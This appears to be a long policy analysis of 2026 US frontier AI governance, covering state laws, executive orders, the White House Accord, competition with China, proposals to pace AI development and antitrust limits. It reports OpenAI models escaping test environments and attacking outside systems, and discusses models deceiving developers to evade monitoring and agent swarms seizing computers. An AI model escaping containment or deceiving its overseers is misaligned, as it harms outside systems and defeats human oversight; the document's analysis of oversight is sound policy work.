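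Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". The fines are also small. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million under the EU's AI Act and $1 million for a violation in California.

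The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules, since acting too early may entrench a bad rule and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Similarly, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

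But this evidence may not include the incidents that matter most. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was physically injured, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that the company did not have to report the incident to California. Singer and colleagues want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and rewriting this definition would be a sensible first step.

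New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Unlike SB 53, it does not protect whistleblowers.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, also traces the history of outside audit requirements in state laws. The first version of New York's RAISE included such a requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois went further in mid-2026 with SB 315, which makes the audits compulsory.

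All these reports go to state offices. California's emergency office may pass an incident report on to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The United States has agreed to warn China of serious AI incidents, yet only state officials have a legal right to hear of them from the companies.

### Pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, a power known as pre-emption. A president cannot do so by executive order alone. The first serious attempt to pre-empt state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That autumn Republican leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea after several Republicans objected, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida.

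President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state laws. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, the proposal would not create a new regulatory body.

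Congress has not enacted it. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The Democrats' ideas are quite different. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, would address all three questions about accountability in one law. Federal agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI, like those the Energy Department defines for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

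Some of the other proposals are vaguer. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a pause on recursive self-improvement would prohibit. A company might use a coding agent to tidy up its training software, or let an agent run experiments and choose the best results, and it isn't obvious which of these uses a legislator should ban. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new regulation, finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate a model before using it to build its successor, but wonders who would set the criteria.

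In the meantime, the state laws may in effect apply nationwide. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, because California, New York and Illinois are too large to give up. The consultancy KPMG (2026) also thinks a de facto national standard is possible, though it warns clients that the administration may still challenge the laws. This is the Brussels effect within one country, and it is probably stronger than the international version, since a company can withhold a model from Europe much more easily than from California.

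A federal law could widen or narrow the range of deals that Washington can offer abroad. If Congress replaced the state laws with mandatory audits and incident reports, American negotiators would have records to show a foreign government. If it replaced them with almost nothing, the law would be closer to the hypothetical one that capped strictness at 3. A later Congress could lift the cap, but by then companies would have organised to defend it.

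### Thirty days by invitation, nineteen days by order

President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the federal government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounts. His administration showed little interest in replacing it until April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said that the White House was studying an order that would allow such models to be released only after they had been "proven safe".

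The final order was much weaker. Trump postponed the signing of a similar policy in May because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026). The version he signed on 2 June invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, with no penalty for those that decline. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

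The public also cannot find out what the government checks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show its framework for vetting models only to the companies that might take part. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with this. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. If the whole standard is secret, the government can treat companies it likes differently from those it doesn't without outsiders knowing. Some details of how agencies test for cyberweapons should plausibly stay secret, but that does not require keeping the whole standard secret.

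The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued a directive under export-control law that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. A company can't readily check the citizenship of everyone who uses its models, which helps explain why Anthropic withdrew both for all users. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored them on 1 July and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It calls the result a licensing system in practice.

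In force alone, the directive was the strongest domestic measure any government has taken against a frontier developer. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The episode also showed that an American president can take a model off the market almost at once. A president who promised Beijing to hold back a certain kind of model could therefore keep the promise, at least for a while, without a new law from Congress.

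The June directive made Anthropic answer to the executive branch, through the Commerce Department, but did not make the department accountable to anyone in particular. If the department were legally accountable, a company could read the standard before it released a model, officials would have to give reasons for a ban, and a court could overrule them. The export-control statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary rules on public consultation and judicial review because Congress wrote it for cases such as missile parts, where speed and secrecy matter.

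This matters for safety as well as fairness, because officials can use their discretion to demand either fewer restrictions or more. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that earlier in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards for military uses of its models. The dispute went to court. Within a few months, the executive branch had punished Anthropic for being too restrictive and then ordered it to be more restrictive. Each decision may have had good reasons, but no law required officials to reconcile them.

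The government's own use of frontier AI gets even less scrutiny. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, notes that a national security memorandum followed the June order within days, and that both documents aim to speed up adoption of advanced AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work, without the independent testing that a new weapon must pass. It adds that legal protections written for conventional weapons could shield AI companies when their models fail in military use.

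Foreign governments have their own reason to prefer a statute. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. A promise that rests on an executive order may therefore not last beyond the term of the president who made it.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September came a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53. It fills about a page, plus signatures, and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and after release. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into systems without authorization. The second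 is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that faults get fixed. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become laws or regulations, but the companies accepted them either way.

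The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after the companies met its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies (SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns) should have formed its internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

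There is a good case for the Accord as a fast first step. Legislators spent most of 2025 on SB 53, which makes outside audits optional. Six companies, including the three American leaders, accepted outside audits by signing the Accord, with auditors due three months later. Because all of them signed, none has to worry that an audit will burden it alone. The companies will have to hire auditors and decide what to measure, and their experience would help Congress if it later made the audits compulsory. The Seoul promises helped in a similar way, by giving European and American legislators a practice to write into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose own proposals go much further, took roughly this view when he told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

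A public promise can also acquire some legal force by accident. If a company writes its Accord commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has sued firms for breaking published privacy promises. Neither form of enforcement is certain, and a company could avoid California's by leaving its audit plans out of its framework.

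The case against the Accord is that each company still judges its own conduct. The company writes the minimum standards, chooses and pays the auditor, and receives the findings. When an accountant audits a listed company's finances, by contrast, the accounting rules come from outside the company, investors read the result, and an accountant who signs a false statement risks a lawsuit. The White House has set no rule about who may act as an auditor under the Accord, and the companies have not had to promise to publish anything. If an auditor reports serious problems to the board, the board can carry on without changing anything.

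The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards. At first, an auditor may have nothing definite to audit against. A firm could meet every deadline by the end of January without anyone having examined a model.

The Accord may also make legislation harder. Basu reports that David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". People who think the problem is solved will see little need for Congress to act, and may cite the Accord as a reason to override the state laws.

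On balance, the Accord seems worth having because it creates jobs inside the companies for people whose work is to find faults. How much more it achieves depends mainly on whether anyone outside the companies sees the auditors' findings. If the findings stay with the boards, federal officials will understand the companies' models no better after January than they did in September.

### The argument from competition with China

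American officials mainly cite competition with China as their reason for not regulating the companies more tightly. Sacks wrote in May 2026, as quoted by CGTN, that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and that the country must clear away bureaucratic hurdles to win the AI race. CSIS finds the same priority in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

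Defenders of an American lead argue that the country with the best AI will gain large military and economic advantages, and that its companies will set the standards others use. They say that China is close behind and that American rules help it to catch up or overtake, because the rules take up American developers' time, staff and money, and the Chinese government will not impose an equal burden on its own developers. They often add a moral premise, that the world would be less free, and perhaps less safe, if an authoritarian state had the strongest systems. They conclude that binding rules at home should wait at least until China accepts similar ones, which puts international agreement before domestic regulation.

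The claim about unequal burdens is weaker than it sounds. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, and providers must pass a security assessment and register before they launch a service that could influence public opinion. Those rules largely concern political content and do little about a model that hacks other companies. But they delay Chinese products, and Chinese developers have still kept up reasonably well.

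The legal scholar Gilad Abiri attacks the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules in order to win, and says that its three promises are false. The first is a lasting lead. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for an advantage that disappears in months. The second is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. The third is national security. He thinks deregulation damages it in the near term by giving adversaries tools for information warfare, later by making biological weapons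 easier to build, and eventually by putting uncontrollable AI into use.

His point about innovation is the weakest of these for limits on frontier AI, because developers have nothing like the electric car or DuPont's substitutes to sell instead. It is stronger for audits and reporting rules, which may reassure customers.

Abiri's security argument is stronger, but it doesn't remove the dilemma between countries unless most of the harm from a reckless model falls on the country that builds it. If a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen that spreads everywhere, American rules offer only partial protection. His own image of countries deregulating against each other also suggests that somebody has to get China to change course too.

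### How much lead a rule would use up

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, which Finke put at about seven months. This is compatible with Abiri's percentages, because one system can stay several months ahead of another throughout a period and still score almost the same on a test at the end. Time is the more useful measure for judging a rule because it can be compared with the delay the rule would cause.

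If every American developer had to wait 30 days before each release, the United States' lead in released models would shrink from seven months to about six. It would not keep shrinking, because every release would be delayed by the same 30 days, and developers could continue training during the wait. By the same reasoning, the 90 days in the early drafts of the June order would have shortened the lead by three months. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident within 72 hours would have almost no effect on the lead.

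With a rule that slows the rate of progress, however, the loss accumulates. If developers in the two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, and the rule slows only American developers, to a fraction *s* of that pace, the American lead shrinks by 1 − *s* months each month. A seven-month lead then lasts 7/(1 − *s*) months.

| American pace as a share of China's | How long a seven-month lead lasts |
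|---|---|
| 90% | 70 months |
| 75% | 28 months |
| 50% | 14 months |
| Complete halt | 7 months |

These figures probably overstate how fast China would catch up. Chinese developers learn much from American models and published research, so they might slow down too if they had less to learn from. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but a developer seven months ahead could pull away if AI begins to speed up its own development. Singer and colleagues list this recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to prepare for. Defenders of the lead can fairly object that Abiri, who treats any advantage as temporary, does not address this possibility. However, a developer is also most likely to lose control of what it builds if AI is speeding up its own development.

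The argument from competition is therefore strong against a long unilateral slowdown but very weak against the state laws. It can even support some rules, such as the requirement that developers protect their model weights from theft, which CSIS found in nearly all the frameworks it compared. If a Chinese agency stole the weights of the best American model, the United States would immediately lose its lead in that model, so a law that forces companies to guard the weights helps to preserve that lead. The administration has itself imposed a heavier burden on an American developer than anything in SB 53. It kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for nineteen days in June because it judged that unrestricted access was the greater danger to national security.

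The most thoughtful defenders of the American lead want it so that there is time to fix safety problems. A country that is seven months ahead can stop for three months and still be in front. This is a good argument for keeping a lead, but not for leaving companies unregulated, because the lead belongs to the country and not to any one company. Three American developers are roughly level, and if one of them stops for three months, the other two will take its customers long before a Chinese rival does. The country can use its lead for safety only if somebody has the authority to make all three stop together. All three have signed the Accord, but it gives nobody that authority.

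## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI: company, national and global steps

Two months before the leading American developers signed the Accord, more than a thousand of their workers asked the US government to help create a way to slow all the companies down together. A week before that request, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The incident changed the debate because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the more capable model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

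OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Several outside experts thought the models might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to stop development until it had better controls, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether they had. Nolan reports that OpenAI has not confirmed whether they did.

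### An international request to one government

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Its one request is that Washington back international work on the technical means and institutions for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to didn't want one, but wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

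In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The named signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. But they signed as individuals, and no company made a commitment.

The signatories addressed their request for international action to the US government alone. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their explanation that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone. So there is a prisoner's dilemma among companies inside a larger one among countries, and the US government can act on both. It can bind the leading American companies by law, and it can negotiate with China, which no company can do on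 its own. It had also begun monitoring releases of frontier models, and the signatories asked it to build on that work.

The wording probably helped too. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. An administration that rejects global governance of AI could still fund research on tools without accepting any limit.

In Putnam's terms, the statement matters because industry is usually the group that narrows a government's win-set, and here many of the people whose work a limit would slow were asking for the means to impose one. At least one member of Congress, Gottheimer of New Jersey, responded to it by backing the international effort and calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" at home (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

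### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei has set out the most detailed plan of any company head, in three essays over about five months. He had long been sceptical of slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, mainly concerned what companies release. Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois on the grounds that nobody yet knew what to require. Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and he based his proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft safety. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological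 weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. These testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei thought more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

The same month, Anthropic's research institute went further on one point, writing that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This was a conditional commitment from a company rather than a state, but in June the leading developers had no way to verify one another's conduct.

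On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the July incident. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

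By 30 November, Amodei (2026) was proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that frontier AI legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and more general measures to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes further passages in which Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. He also disagrees with David Sacks, arguing that liability alone is not enough.

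In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, a small voluntary version of the speed limit he wants in law.

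Between June and November, Amodei went from wanting outsiders to intervene when a finished model is released to wanting them to intervene during its development. That fits the July incident, where the harm came before any release.

### What each step supplies to the next

The September plan has three steps, which Amodei says "do not need to be taken strictly in order".

The first step is to embed evaluators in an AI company, for example from the evaluation institute METR. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of others. By November it had begun working with such evaluators.

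The next step is coordination among democracies, in which companies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons. The last step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The November essay names China and says Washington should maintain export controls in the meantime.

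Embedded evaluators make coordination among companies possible, because companies have little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if they can't check it. Suppose three companies agree that a person must approve every experiment their AI agents propose. If one of them stopped doing this, its customers wouldn't notice, but an evaluator working in its offices with access to its records might. Amodei therefore calls the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

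Coordination among democracies would in turn let their negotiators show Beijing a limit that already applied to their own companies and explain how evaluators checked it. Coordination could also make the limit easier for those companies to accept, as the aerosol ban did for American CFC producers, because they would want their Chinese competitors to face the same limit.

However, evidence that convinces other companies is less likely to convince other governments. OpenAI might believe METR's report on Anthropic, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust an American institute whose access depends on an American company. Global coordination would need its own checks, and governments could start designing them before the companies have agreed on anything. This is a good reason not to treat the plan as a strict sequence.

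### OpenAI's position

Altman replied to the September essay the day it appeared, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access. His stated reason for pacing differs somewhat from Amodei's. On a podcast quoted by Axios, he talked about giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities, while Amodei puts more weight on giving researchers time to make the models themselves safer.

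They also differ on what has to come first. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies or at least permit them. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's pauses have so far followed accidents. Fortune reported in late September that the company was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

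### Who chooses the overseer?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that a company should not design its own oversight. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that banks listen to them because the government can impose heavy fines.

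He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned that much would be living on money from people invested in Anthropic's success. If they earned a fifth of that while doing similar work beside Anthropic's employees, they would sooner or later apply for a job at the company. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed in 2001. He cites another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

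Amodei can reply that in the same essay he asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and that his November principles would put them into law. A statute could fix the most important weakness by stopping a company from dismissing evaluators who find a problem. It would do less about pay, since government bank examiners also earn less than bankers and leave to join banks. Legislators would need separate rules for this, such as a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the company.

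A statute would not resolve Karpf's broader complaint that Amodei supports the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. If the law requires what Anthropic already does, its rivals bear most of the new cost. DuPont also wanted rules that suited its business, and the ozone treaty was still a good one, so self-interest doesn't prove that a rule is bad. But it is a reason for legislators to take evidence from people outside the companies, and for a public body to choose the evaluators.

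Karpf said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The training delay is some evidence that he will accept a commercial cost. But Anthropic chose the length of that delay, and nobody else can extend it.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

American antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, and a deal between competitors to limit output is one of the clearest examples. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, a deal between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

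The companies' risk would depend on the design. Felstead works from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers. The others then pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and reduced the danger. The table compares three versions of the scheme with a pause required by law.

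| Design | Antitrust risk | How well it would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Poorly; rivals can carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate; one company's failed test still stops another's work | Better, if the auditor enforces the contracts |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High; a court may condemn it outright | Better, if they can check and punish cheating |
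| Congress requires a pause at set thresholds | Little; obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Best within one country, once Congress acts |

The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists. Safety is not a reliable defence, since the Supreme Court rejected it when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test this.

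Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, they argue that the company heads reached an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules. The endorsements seem weak evidence of an agreement, since none of them set a limit on anyone's output. The case may still make lawyers more cautious about the private meetings that a real agreement would require.

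Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety drew little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration dismissed a broader request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

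Their suspicion is reasonable, because industries have often used safety as a cover for restricting competition. A middle course is to keep existing law and add official guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by a business lobby, found almost no support for a special exemption from Congress. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but that guidance would help. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than one would guess from the argument over a waiver.

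Altman is therefore probably right that companies can begin without an antitrust exemption by inviting evaluators in or comparing test methods, but a binding agreement to limit how fast they all develop models would probably need one. A law that imposed the limit directly would largely remove the antitrust problem, which is a practical argument for putting national rules ahead of an agreement between companies.

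### The state legislators' call

Some state legislators wanted the companies to act first. On 3 September, the five lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors say that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act, and that the framework would not replace state, federal or international action.

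The legislators have a point about speed, since a few companies could agree on a text in weeks if they wanted to. But the legislators were asking competitors for something close to the riskiest private design in the table, and their statement does not mention antitrust law. Even if federal agencies declined to sue, state attorneys general could, including those of the legislators' own states. A state law that required specific steps would protect the companies better than a public appeal.

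By mid-September, employees of the AI laboratories had asked the federal government for tools, state legislators had asked the laboratories for an agreement, and Amodei had asked the federal government for permission to negotiate one. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and attributed efforts to limit the technology to a "conspiracy". The Accord followed within weeks but set no limit on the pace of AI development.

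### The cost of slowing down alone

In its June essay, Anthropic's institute argued that if one company paused alone, it would change who led without giving society the deliberation it lacks, and that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Yet five months later, Anthropic delayed its own training while its rivals remained free to continue.

Amodei's explanation is a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing weeks of training, so the promise is weak evidence that rivals would match a delay.

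Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. Anthropic's example carries more weight if the company leads the field, but leading makes everyone go faster. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. Spreading Anthropic's practices would not justify the faster pace if, as he believes, even the best of them are woefully inadequate for future systems.

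A short delay makes the most sense as a trial. Anthropic can find out what it loses by slowing down and what its researchers achieve with the time, and legislators could use the results. A delay is less convincing as a way to make competitors slow down, since they gain customers by keeping their pace.

### A slowdown that leaves out China

Even if all American companies slowed down together, Chinese developers could keep going. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills aimed at this, including one on chip security. Anthropic has also argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient for frontier models.

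The seven-month American lead that Finke estimated limits what this can achieve. If the United States halved its pace and China kept its earlier one, the lead would be gone in 14 months, and safety work would have gained seven months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but still couldn't gain more than seven months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so the rest would have to come from slowing China, through export controls or by agreement.

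Those two methods may conflict. Export controls lengthen the US lead, which gives the US more room to slow down at home. But Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and tight controls could look like an attempt to keep it there. The controls would help negotiations if Washington offered to relax them as part of a deal, but Amodei's plan is to keep them tight.

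In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks the plan relies far too little on China's cooperation. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead would allow. His group expects Anthropic's delay to gain only days. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

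Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. A domestic slowdown combined with export controls might be enough if a year or two of careful work would solve most of the problem. If solving it takes much longer, a domestic slowdown is useful mainly as preparation for an international deal.

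Lifland's ordering is also open to the bargaining-chip objection, because a country that has already paused can't offer to pause in exchange for something. It can still threaten to resume, but a complete halt would use up a seven-month lead in seven months, so American negotiators would need to be talking to Beijing by the time the pause began.

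## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

American and Chinese officials talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, though not about a pause. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. By November, their governments had a regular AI dialogue and had promised to build an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A government can agree to both without passing a law, but it may need one to send a useful warning. If so, that would suggest that domestic accountability and international coordination are not separate problems.

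### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, described the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi mainly wanted to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, Beijing had reasons to keep talking to Washington that had little to do with AI safety.

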